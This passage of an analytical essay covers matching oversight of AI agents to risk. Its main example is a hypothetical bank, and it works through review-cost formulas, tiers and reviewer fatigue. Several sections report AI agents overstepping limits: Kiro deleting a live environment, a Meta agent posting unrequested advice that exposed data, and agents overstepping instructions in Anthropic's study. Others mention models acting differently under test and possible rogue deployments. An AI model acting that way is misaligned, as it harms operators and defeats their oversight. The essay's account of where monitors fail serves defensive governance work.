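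Exposure of a real breach shouldn't count as a burden, since finding breaches is the purpose of monitoring. But Reed and colleagues argue that companies will prefer not to know about harm when the knowledge comes too late to prevent it but early enough to establish responsibility. A regulator that asks for more records may therefore need to stop operators from keeping fewer of their own.

### The argument for different levels of monitoring

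The argument for proportionality starts from three claims: monitoring takes resources, agents differ in risk, and extra monitoring prevents more harm with some agents than with others. If all three are true, watching every agent equally closely would waste resources on some agents and neglect others.

The burdens above make the claim about cost hard to dispute at present, though cheaper automated monitoring may weaken it.

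The claim that agents differ in risk is partly well supported. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Severity depends a lot on what an agent can access, as the bank's three agents show. Likelihood is much harder to judge. Reed and colleagues consider agents less predictable than employees and note that an agent's behaviour can drift over time. Ebers distinguishes risks, which have known probabilities, from uncertainties, which nobody can quantify. Many of the dangers of AI agents are probably uncertainties.

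Better measurement might help match monitoring to risk. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose using a model's internal activity to measure how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues goals. Regulators could then set limits for each industry. The proposal still needs testing, and a score for the model alone would be the same whether or not the agent can send money.

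The claim about benefits matters most, and it doesn't follow from the claim about risk. Extra monitoring is most useful where it can still change what happens. If the payment agent can empty an account in a second, more detailed logs would do little to prevent that, while a cap on payments would do a lot.

Hampton offers some evidence that the benefits of inspection differ. Trading standards officers inspected 22% of alcohol measures and found 2% of those inaccurate, but inspected only 10% of traders' weights and found 6% of those inaccurate. Checks on weights therefore found errors three times as often. The errors in weights probably mattered more too, since most alcohol measures are designed to fail in the customer's favour. Hampton calculated that inspecting 20% of weights and 5% of alcohol measures would have required 250,000 fewer inspections.

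The figures are suggestive but inconclusive. Alcohol measures may have been accurate partly because officers checked them so often, in which case fewer checks would have led to more errors. The figures are also averages, and a regulator needs to know what the next inspection would find.

To illustrate the argument with invented figures, suppose an employee at the bank can check any action for £1 and catches 80% of errors.

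| Agent | Errors | Average loss per error | Expected loss per action | Loss prevented by a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment agent | 1 in 10,000 | £50,000 | £5.00 | £4.00 |
| Refund agent | 1 in 500 | £40 | £0.08 | £0.064 |
| Meeting agent | 1 in 50 | £5 | £0.10 | £0.08 |

Checking every payment prevents four times as much loss as it costs, even though the payment agent makes the fewest errors. Checking every refund costs more than 15 times what it saves. The bank should still sample refunds, because a sample can reveal a pattern of fraud that costs far more than any single mistake. In general, it should increase the monitoring of each agent until further monitoring would cost as much as the harm it prevents. A full calculation would also include privacy and the other burdens, which are hard to price.

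The conclusion also assumes that somebody can tell agents apart by risk accurately enough, and without spending more than the savings. Some financial supervisors already work on this assumption. Under a Canadian guideline that takes effect in May 2027, a model's risk rating will determine how intensively a bank reviews it, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026).

### If automated monitoring becomes nearly free

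AI systems can already read logs far faster than people can. Reed and colleagues think real-time oversight of agents is feasible only through automation. They cite the Mills Review, a 2026 report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which recommended that the authority develop AI agents to help it supervise firms. If such monitoring cost almost nothing, the bank could seemingly ignore proportionality and watch all three of its agents as closely as possible.

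Reading a transcript intrudes on an employee about as much when it costs a penny as when it costs £10, although cheap monitoring does weaken the financial argument for limiting it. Cheap monitoring might intrude more overall, because high costs used to ensure that most conversations went unread. Even a free monitor would take up staff time. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 200,000 meeting summaries a year, the bank's staff would have 2,000 false alarms to investigate.

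The best response is probably to raise the minimum level of monitoring for every agent. An automated check that stores nothing and reports only serious problems imposes little burden, so even the meeting agent could have one. Agents would then differ in how long the bank keeps their records, who may read those records and whether a monitor can halt the agent's work.

### Rare catastrophes

Averages can be very misleading when the worst outcome is rare and enormous. Suppose one payment in a billion triggers a chain of errors that costs £5 billion. This adds £5 to the expected loss from each payment and doubles the figure in the table. If the true chance is one in 100 million, the added loss is £50. The bank could process a million payments without incident in either case, so it couldn't tell from its records which probability was right.

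A clean record is good evidence about common mistakes, but very weak evidence about a disaster so rare that nobody would expect to see it in a million payments. This is a problem for the Singapore Consensus's advice to relax approval requirements as agents prove reliable.

Boddy and Joseph cite the view that even a small probability of catastrophe from runaway agents is intolerable. They propose a hard ceiling on how much agency developers may build into a system, similar to the thresholds for nuclear material. Below the ceiling, limits would still vary with risk.

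Defenders of proportionality can rightly reply that a strict rule against a terrible outcome may be proportionate, because a fair balance takes severity into account. But balancing gives little guidance when nobody knows how likely the outcome is. Ebers lists four possible aims for regulation, taken from the legal scholar Cary Coglianese: eliminating risk, reducing it to an acceptable level, reducing it until the cost becomes unbearable, and balancing it against cost. A regulator could reasonably aim for an acceptable level of risk for catastrophes and balance costs and benefits for everything else.

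The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on averages, but it doesn't justify watching every agent equally. Someone can imagine a disaster involving almost any agent, and if that were enough, no amount of monitoring would be excessive. The regulator should have to explain how the agent could plausibly cause the catastrophe and how monitoring would stop it. Often a cap would work better than monitoring. For example, limiting a payment agent to £1 million a day would prevent it from losing £5 billion in an afternoon.

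### Many low-risk agents

Agents that are harmless individually can also be dangerous in large numbers. Reed and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models and trained on overlapping data may settle on the same strategy even if the companies running them don't collaborate. In financial markets, this could lead them all to sell at once. In April 2025, the Bank of England raised a similar concern about AI trading.

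Suppose 300 banks run their refund agents on the same model, and fraudsters discover a wording that gets those agents to approve false claims. If each bank loses £20,000, the total is £6 million, yet no single bank has lost enough to justify monitoring its agent closely.

This shows that assessing agents one at a time can lead to too little monitoring. The remedy is to assess the group as a whole too, which doesn't require collecting everyone's full logs. Each bank could report its daily refund totals and the reasons for them, and the regulator could look for a jump across many banks at once. Such reports would cost little and reveal almost nothing about individual customers.

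Totals show a problem only after losses have begun, which may be too late in a market crash. The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has therefore recommended AI-specific stress tests, which would let supervisors see, before a real crisis, how firms' systems might behave together.

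## From risk assessment to level of monitoring

An operator that accepts proportionality still has to decide how closely to watch each agent. The usual procedure is to list the agents, score their risk, sort them into tiers, set what staff record and review in each tier, and define what triggers a reassessment. The difficult part is deciding how much human review a given risk justifies, because reviewers cost money and miss things.

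Many companies don't seem to match monitoring to risk. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that companies decide what to monitor based on engineering budgets when they should base it on risk. They compare this to a hospital that chooses which patients to monitor based on the price of the sensors. Monitoring everything closely isn't realistic either, because a bank that logged every reasoning step and tool call would face impractical storage and processing costs. They want companies to record less about each agent and concentrate on high-stakes uses. An industry-wide format for logs will take time, but a company can start sorting its agents into tiers now.

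Srikumar and Nguyen also consider the objection that companies should restrict agents instead of monitoring them. They reply that restrictions work only against failures somebody predicted. This is partly right, but a payment cap also limits losses that nobody foresaw.

### Listing the agents

An operator can't assess agents it doesn't know it has, so it first needs a list of all its agents. IMDA's warning about agent sprawl suggests that many operators will find agents they didn't know about. The list should have a separate entry for each use, even where several agents share one language model.

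*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts: the model, the scaffold that supplies its tools and memory, and the harness, the software that turns the model's output into actions and may stop the agent to ask for approval. An agent's entry in the list could sensibly record all three. The bank would also record which accounts the payment agent can draw on and which employee is responsible for it.

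The list should say which other agents each agent deals with. Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into tiers by who governs them. In the simplest tier, one organisation controls every agent. In the next, several organisations share a set of rules, and in the last, agents interact on the open internet with no common authority. If customers began sending their own AI agents to argue with the bank's refund agent, the system would move from the simplest tier to the last, and the bank could no longer correct both sides of the conversation. These tiers mainly determine which controls are available. An operator still needs a measure of risk to decide how intensively to use them.

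### Scoring stakes, reversibility and affordances

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) offers a fairly simple way to score that risk. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, and Srikumar leads its AI safety work. Its framework has three factors:

- Stakes are how serious the consequences of a failure could be. Access to sensitive financial data makes them high, while scheduling and summarising are low-stakes tasks.
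- Reversibility is how easily someone can correct a failure. Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible.
- Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do. An agent that picks its own tools and remembers earlier sessions has more of them than an agent with a fixed workflow.

The bank might score its agents like this:

| Agent | Stakes | Reversibility | Affordances |
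|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting agent | Low for the summaries, high for the transcripts | High while summaries stay inside the bank | Few: fixed workflow |
| Refund agent | Moderate | Moderate: the bank can often reclaim a credit | Moderate: interprets complaints and chooses amounts |
| Payment agent | High | Low | Few: fixed workflow |

The meeting agent is hard to place at a single risk level because its task is on Partnership on AI's low-stakes list but its access to confidential data is on the high-stakes list. The first rating concerns wrong summaries, which are a nuisance, and the second concerns leaks, which could be disastrous if they exposed a takeover plan. Checking summaries for accuracy would not address leaks, so the bank should instead restrict where the agent can send text and monitor anything it sends.

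It is safer to put any agent with high stakes and low reversibility in the top tier automatically than to average the three scores. The payment agent has few affordances, so an average could put it in the same tier as the refund agent, even though it can send $50,000 to the wrong account.

Reversibility also affects when monitoring has to happen. A review of refunds can wait until the next morning, but payments need to be reviewed sooner. Affordances matter more for how to monitor. Partnership on AI expects failures to be subtler and more likely to cascade as affordances grow, and recommends layering checks before an action, during it and across a series of steps.

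### Autonomy as a further input

Autonomy is the extent to which an agent's designers let it act without a user's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five levels by the role of the user:

1. Operator (in the sense of a person, not an organisation): the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: the user and the agent share the planning and the work.
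3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for advice.
4. Approver: the user steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for something consequential.
5. Observer: the user can watch the agent and switch it off, but can't otherwise intervene.

The levels are separate from capability, so a very capable agent can still ask permission at every step. If the bank moved its payment agent from level 4 to level 5, the agent's model and tools would stay the same, but the person who might have caught a mistake would be gone. Losing that person is a good reason to raise the agent's tier or add another control.

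High autonomy alone is not a good reason to monitor an agent more closely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can only use a calculator. It is highly autonomous but could do little damage directly.

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, which suggests that operators could reserve their most intensive monitoring for a small share of what agents do. But 87% of calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, where it was probably more useful.

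Some scores look odd. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. Anthropic could see only individual calls and couldn't tell whether the trades were real. An operator knows whether its agent is spending real money, so it should usually do its own scoring, even if an AI system helps.

### When reviewing an action pays

Scores rank the agents, but they don't show where human review becomes worthwhile. To find that point, the bank needs the failure rate *q*, the chance *s* that review catches a failure, the loss *L* that catching it prevents, and the cost *c* of reviewing one action.

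Without review, the expected loss from an action is *q* × *L*. With review, the bank pays *c* and still suffers the failures that the reviewer misses, so its expected cost is *c* + (1 − *s*) × *q* × *L*. Review is therefore cheaper when

*q* × *s* × *L* > *c*.

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that a review costs $2 and catches 80% of failures.

| Agent | Failure rate (*q*) | Loss per failure (*L*) | Benefit of a review (*q* × *s* × *L*) | Worth $2? |
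|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting agent | 1% | $5 | $0.04 | No |
| Refund agent | 0.5% | $200 | $0.80 | No |
| Payment agent | 0.1% | $50,000 | $40 | Yes |

As before, only payments justify reviewing every action. The exact numbers don't matter much for payments, where the benefit is 20 times the cost, or for meeting summaries, where the benefit is a fiftieth of the cost. They matter more for refunds, where the benefit is closer to the cost.

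*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for checking data that software reads from documents. Its version uses the error rate that remains after review, so it can easily include mistakes that reviewers introduce. If the bank's reviewers missed a fifth of bad refunds and wrongly changed 0.4% of good ones, the error rate after review would be about 0.5%, the same as before. If both types of error cost the same, review would then save the bank nothing, even if the review itself were free.

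The rule also treats each action separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) starts from a similar rule, under which an operator reviews either everything or nothing, and then adds the possibility that errors spread from one unreviewed action to the next. For example, if the payment agent saved a wrong account number, every later payment to that supplier would go to the wrong account. When errors spread, reviewing only some actions can be best. In one of the paper's examples, the expected harm from an action is only a third of the cost of reviewing it, but the operator should still review about a fifth of actions.

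The failure rate is probably the hardest of the four quantities to estimate. Testing before launch helps, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list everything a flexible agent might do and comprehensive testing is too expensive for most operators. The bank might therefore put a new agent in a higher tier than its score suggests and move it down as evidence accumulates. This could take a while, because the bank would need about 3,000 payments without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.1%.

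### Adding a cheap automated check

Having a person review every refund costs more than it saves, but a person can review just some of them. Suppose an automated check runs on every refund, flags 2% for a person to review and catches half of the failures. These figures are also illustrative.

Out of 10,000 refunds, 50 are failures. The check flags 200 refunds, 25 of which are failures, so the failure rate among flagged refunds is 12.5%, compared with 0.5% overall. Reviewing a flagged refund is worth 12.5% × 0.8 × $200, or $20, ten times what the review costs.

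| Policy for 10,000 refunds | Cost of review | Loss prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review none | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Review all | $20,000 | $8,000 | −$12,000 |
| Review the 200 flagged | $400 | $4,000 | $3,600 |

The automated check is worth having if it costs less than 36 cents per refund. It misses 25 failures among the other 9,800 refunds. Reviewing those refunds would yield only about 41 cents each, so the bank should check just a small random sample of them.

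The same check would not replace human review of payments. If it flagged 2% of payments and caught half the failures, reviewing an unflagged payment would still be worth about $20.

Using a test that needs little computation to decide where to run a more demanding one is an old idea in computing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to 2001 work by Viola and Jones on detecting objects in images, where a quick first test ruled out most of the picture. Anthropic now uses this approach to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its models. Its original filters, Constitutional Classifiers, increased the computation required by 23.7%. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the new version adds about 1% and wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, 87% fewer than before.

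*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the company's technical paper, shows where the savings came from. In an early version, a small classifier read all traffic and passed about 10% to a larger one. This cost 5.4 times less than running a single large classifier on everything, but an updated large classifier accounted for a threefold reduction by itself. The small classifier cost a third as much to run as the large one, but it read everything, so it made up about 77% of the total cost. The researchers then replaced it with a probe, a simple calculation on the model's own internal activity, which costs almost nothing. A two-stage system therefore saves a lot only if its first stage is very cheap. The 1% figure is for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, and it would be higher for a model that is cheaper to run.

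*Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, points out that such systems give up coverage because the stronger classifier checks only what the weaker one flags. If the bank's automated check doesn't recognise a new type of fraud, reviewers will see it only if it happens to be in the random sample. OpenAI instead monitors all external use of its Astra model that involves tools, at what it calls significant computing cost.

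### False alarms

Seven out of eight flagged refunds in the example are fine. This is acceptable because a false alarm costs only $2 and a missed failure costs $200. Even if the check still caught only half of the failures, it could flag up to 20% of refunds before the average review cost more than it saved.

False alarms are more of a problem when a check blocks actions automatically. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode that replaces most requests for the user's approval with an automated check. The agent can read files freely and edit those in the user's project, where edits are easy to undo. Riskier actions, such as running commands, go to a fast filter that leans towards blocking, and a slower filter examines whatever the fast one flags.

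Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the slower filter cut this to 0.4%. But in 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

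A 17% miss rate is a big improvement for a programmer who would otherwise have switched off all checks. The same rate would be too high for the payment agent, and Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

### Tired reviewers

The rule treats *s* as fixed, but people get worse at reviewing as the queue grows. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in security operations centres, who deal with thousands of alerts a day, experience burnout. Many of the alerts are false, and staff routinely miss the important ones.

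*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated reviewer fatigue using 125 actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes for a set number of reviews, then became steadily less reliable. When that number was 50, the safest policy sent 72% of actions to the reviewer and let 22% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to the reviewer let 39% of the dangerous ones through. The simulation involved no human reviewers, and its result depends on the assumption that reviewers tire.

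Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands while working on coding tasks. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

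Given these results, the assumed 80% catch rate looks optimistic. The table below shows what a review is worth at lower rates, with everything else unchanged.

| Chance that review catches a failure | Payment | Flagged refund |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $40 | $20 |
| 13.6% | $6.80 | $3.40 |
| 5% | $2.50 | $1.25 |

At 5%, reviewing flagged refunds is no longer worth the cost. Reviewing payments is still barely worth it, but it reduces the expected loss per payment only from $50 to $47.50. Review can therefore be worth its cost and still leave an agent almost as dangerous as before. The bank would do much better to cap payments or improve its automated check.

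Anthropic sells the product that did well in this comparison, and its testers were working on somebody else's code in a test environment. Bank employees who check payments full time may do better. The bank could find out by planting fake errors in the queue and counting how many its staff catch.

How a system asks for review also seems to matter. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to take individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. A plan gives people something to disagree with, so at the bank, an employee who sees the day's proposed payments to one supplier together may notice more than one who approves them one at a time.

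Better flagging of mistakes also reduces the amount of work people have to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An operator choosing between agents should therefore consider both how many mistakes each one makes and how reliably those mistakes can be flagged.

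### What reviewers need

Even an alert reviewer may be unable to spot a failure. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) studied a biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent's answer was within the accepted range, so it passed. The scientists later found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at about the average speed.

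The bank's payment agent could make the same kind of mistake. If it copied a supplier's account number from last month's invoice without checking the new one, every payment would look correct until the supplier changed banks. A reviewer who saw only the payee and the amount would approve the payments even after that.

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four components: knowing what the agent can and can't do, observing its actions, controlling its behaviour, and intervening in time when it fails. They find that developers mostly provide a way to intervene, often a pause button, and neglect the knowledge and observation people need to use it well. A payments reviewer would need to see the invoice, know roughly what the supplier normally charges, and have the authority to hold the payment without a manager complaining about the delay. A reviewer without these takes the blame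 for failures they had little chance of preventing, a position the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

Their fieldwork covers a scientific setting where method matters more than usual, whereas a bank may not care how its meeting agent produces a good summary. But the four components are a useful test of whether a review should get a high *s* in the rule. They also affect *c*, since a review that meets all four will probably take longer and cost more than $2.

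### Setting what to log and review

Logs need limits for the same reason. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. The record ran to 7,230 words, and nobody will read that much for every refund.

Srikumar and Nguyen suggest that a shared format for logs should cover which model the agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. Operators may struggle to get even this information. In *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI found that the software that companies use to build agents doesn't consistently produce the records needed for monitoring. Operators should check what will be recorded before they buy or build an agent, because they can't review activity that wasn't logged.

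For the bank, the tiers might look like this:

| Tier | Agent | What the bank logs | What people review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Meeting agent | Which transcript it read and where the summary went | A small sample of summaries, and any attempt to send text outside the bank |
| Middle | Refund agent | The complaint, the amount, the reason and the data it consulted | Refunds that the automated check flags, plus a random sample |
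| High | Payment agent | The invoice, the payee checks, each tool call and the approval | Every payment before it leaves, within a daily cap |

All three would also have baseline monitoring, the light automated check that every agent gets.

### When to assess an agent again

A risk score describes an agent at one moment, so it can become outdated. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. The certificate would lapse if the agent's model, tools or surroundings changed, though renewal after a minor change could be quick. Sidhu and colleagues would revisit monitoring after similar changes, which is sensible whether or not anyone issues certificates. If the meeting agent gained the ability to send email, for example, some of its mistakes would become irreversible.

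The review rule also gives some numerical triggers for reassessing the agent. On the illustrative figures, reviewing every refund would become worth the cost if the average loss from a bad refund rose from $200 to $500, or if the failure rate rose from 0.5% to 1.25%. The bank could set alerts slightly below those thresholds. It could also reassess the agent after any serious incident or a sudden change in how many refunds the automated check flags, and once a year to catch slower changes.

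An agent's autonomy can increase without anyone deciding that it should. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention. But an agent that the bank assessed at level 4 could be running close to level 5 a few months later because staff had got used to it. The bank should therefore check how employees use each agent, as well as what the settings allowed at the time of the assessment.

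## When the risk assessment is wrong

Matching monitoring to risk works only if the risk assessment is correct. An operator that wrongly puts an agent in a low tier is unlikely to notice the mistake, because it will rarely look at what the agent does. An assessment can be wrong because nobody knew what the agent could do, because the agent changed afterwards, because it interacts with other agents, or because the operator had a reason to understate the risk.

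### Incidents at Amazon and Meta

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, let an AI coding agent called Kiro change a system that customers use to explore their costs. Four people familiar with the matter said that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. The interruption to the system lasted 13 hours. Amazon blames user error and says it was a "coincidence" that AI tools were involved, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it had the permissions of the engineer using it, which were broader than expected because of a human error.

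An assessment beforehand would probably have put Kiro in a middle tier, because a cost-reporting tool is less critical than most of what a cloud company runs and two people would have had to approve each change. But an assessor who checked Kiro's actual permissions would have found an agent that could delete a live system on its own, which belongs in the top tier. Amazon's explanation that the fault lay in the permissions doesn't change this, because the assessment needed to cover them.

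In March 2026, a Meta employee asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted a reply without being told to. The colleague followed its advice, which exposed sensitive company and user data to employees who had no permission to see it. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed the agent's guidance was faulty and said the data did not leak outside the company. The exposure lasted about two hours and triggered a "Sev-1" alert, the second-highest level on Meta's scale.

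Meta's agent would probably have been in a low tier. Answering colleagues' questions looks harmless, and a person decides whether to follow the advice. The agent never changed any permissions itself. To spot the risk, an assessor would have had to ask who reads the agent's answers and what those people can do. But applying that test strictly would put almost every agent in a high tier, since someone with broad permissions may read any agent's answers. It would be more practical to require a second person to approve any change that widens access to sensitive data, whether an agent or a colleague suggested it.

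The two incidents suggest that an assessor should spend at least as much time on an agent's surroundings as on its model. However, these risks are easy to see in hindsight, and two incidents are too few to show how often assessments fail.

### Capabilities that nobody knew about

Even the companies that build the most advanced models can be unsure what those models can do. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for risks from AI that automates research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low. But METR, which had seen extensive non-public data, thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. A bank that buys access to a model has far less evidence than either organisation.

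Better tests would help, but researchers disagree about what to measure. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has yet established how to measure the risk that more powerful AI systems will try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, by miclchen, cites a finding from the International AI Safety Report 2026 that models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, its risk score will be too low.

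METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without people knowing. The finding is serious, but an operator can't convert "plausibly" into the failure rate needed to calculate whether review is worth its cost.

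Some familiar safeguards also depend on knowing in advance what might happen. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that someone has to specify what should trigger an emergency off switch, and that undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to. Limits on access, like the cap on payments, are more reliable when the risk assessment is wrong, as long as the agent can't change them.

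### Changes after the assessment

The EU's AI Act implicitly treats the risk of an AI system as fairly stable once it is in use, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. They show how this can be wrong with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. In the first trial, at Anthropic's office, the agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. After Anthropic improved the model and the oversight tools, the agent performed much better in the company's offices. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

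An assessor who had watched only the improved trial would reasonably have given the agent a good score. That score would have been wrong in the new setting, even though the agent's software was the same. The bank could make a similar mistake if it tested its refund agent on ordinary complaints and then opened it to customers who share tips online about getting refunds.

Changes to the agent itself are easier to catch. The bank could record the model version, tools and permissions it assessed, and have software compare this record with the live agent before each task. If they differed, the agent would stop or move to the top tier until someone had looked at it. This comparison might have caught Kiro's extra permissions. It would not detect a change in customers' behaviour, which is one reason to repeat assessments even when the software has not changed. METR considers periodic assessments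 of a whole company more promising than a single assessment when a model is released.

### Interactions among agents

Agents can cause harm together even when each one works as intended. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) describes how German fuel prices rose after sellers' pricing algorithms started responding to one another, although nobody had explicitly agreed to raise them. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems reacted to one another and cut market value by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes. These systems were much simpler than today's AI agents, but the difficulty for an assessor is the same. Assessed on its own, an algorithm that sets the price of petrol at one filling station would almost certainly go in a low tier, because the stakes are low and its owner can reverse any price in seconds.

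Something similar could happen inside the bank. Suppose the meeting agent mishears a supplier's new account number, and the payment agent later takes the number from the meeting summary. The low-tier agent's error would then cause a high-tier loss. The bank could prevent this by banning the payment agent from using summaries, or by checking any summary that supplies payment details as strictly as the payment itself. Both measures require someone to know that the two agents are connected. Agents can also create connections that no assessor would have listed, as they did in the Hugging Face breach when they turned a shared software service into a message board.

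People can exploit the same weakness deliberately. Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe a cyberattack, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which state-linked organisers divided the work into tasks that looked innocuous. Claude carried out the tasks without knowing what they were for, and a reviewer who checked them one at a time might have found nothing wrong.

The European Commission's draft guidelines on reporting serious AI incidents assume that a single system is at fault. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want them to cover interactions between systems and harm that builds up over many events. They also want a way for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report problems. Such a channel would be particularly useful for incidents like the rise in fuel prices, because no company would see a malfunction in its own records and drivers would notice only that petrol had become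 expensive.

### Random checks in every tier

The simplest way for an operator to look for signs of errors in its risk assessments is to check a small random sample of what every agent does, including agents in the lowest tier. If the bank reviewed only the agents it had rated high-risk, it would never collect evidence that it had rated another agent too low. Because the sample comes from real work, it also avoids the problem of models that behave differently in tests.

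If the bank checks a share *p* of actions at random, the chance that it checks at least one of *n* faulty actions is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose a new kind of fraud affects 100 of the bank's 100,000 refunds. Checking 1,000 refunds at random, at $2 each, would cost $2,000 and give the bank about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of coming across the fraud at least once.

The formula optimistically assumes that a reviewer recognises every faulty action. If reviewers catch only a share *s* of the faults they see, *p* becomes *p* × *s*. The table uses the 80% assumed earlier and the 13.6% that Anthropic measured among its testers.

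| Share of actions checked | Reviewers catch every fault | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 55% | 13% |
| 3% | 95% | 91% | 34% |
| 5% | 99% | 98% | 49% |

A careful review of 1% of actions is more likely to find the problem than a careless review of 5%, which is a good reason to keep the sample small and give reviewers time to check it properly.

Random checks are slow to catch errors, however. Even with perfect reviewers, a 1% sample would on average let 99 faulty refunds through before catching one, and by then the bank would have lost about $20,000. Random checks are also nearly useless against a single disastrous action. A 1% sample would have had a 1% chance of selecting Kiro's deletion, and the review would have come too late to prevent it.

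The checks might still have helped at Amazon if they had covered how engineers were using its agents. A senior employee told the Financial Times that in at least two outages, engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem without intervening. The Decoder identifies the tool in the other incident as Amazon Q Developer, though Amazon rejects the newspaper's account. If engineers had routinely skipped approvals, random checks would have offered many chances to find this before anything broke. Software can also check for missing approvals at little expense.

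### Operators that understate the risk

An operator that has to pay for closer monitoring has a reason to describe its agents as safe. The AI Act gives companies a lot of room to do so. It relies on providers to classify their own systems, generally lets them put those systems on the market without a regulator's approval, and requires external assessment only in limited circumstances.

Even honest providers can struggle to classify a system's risk. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%. For instance, it is unclear whether an agent that trains a company's own staff counts as part of a vocational training institution, which would make it high-risk.

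Random checks on declarations, with a penalty for false ones, can make honesty the cheaper choice. Let *G* be what the operator saves by claiming a lower tier, *F* the penalty, and *p* the chance that someone checks the declaration. If a check always exposes a false declaration, honesty pays when

*p* × *F* > *G*.

Suppose the bank would save $200,000 by declaring its payment agent low-risk, and the penalty for a false declaration is $1 million. If a regulator checks one declaration in ten, the expected penalty is only $100,000, so the bank gains by lying. The regulator has to check more than one in five to make lying unprofitable.

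That figure can change a lot with the assumptions. If a check exposes only half of false declarations, the regulator has to check more than two in five. If a bank that gets caught must also repay the $200,000, checking slightly more than one in six is enough. A small company with only $300,000 to lose can't pay a $1 million fine, so the regulator would have to check more than two in three companies like it, or use another penalty, such as suspending the agent.

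A regulator can also use the formula to decide where to send its inspectors. If an operator would save only $20,000 from a lower tier, just over a 2% chance of a check is enough to keep it honest, assuming the same $1 million penalty. Inspectors should therefore concentrate on operators with the most to gain from a lower tier, and keep some random checks for everyone else.

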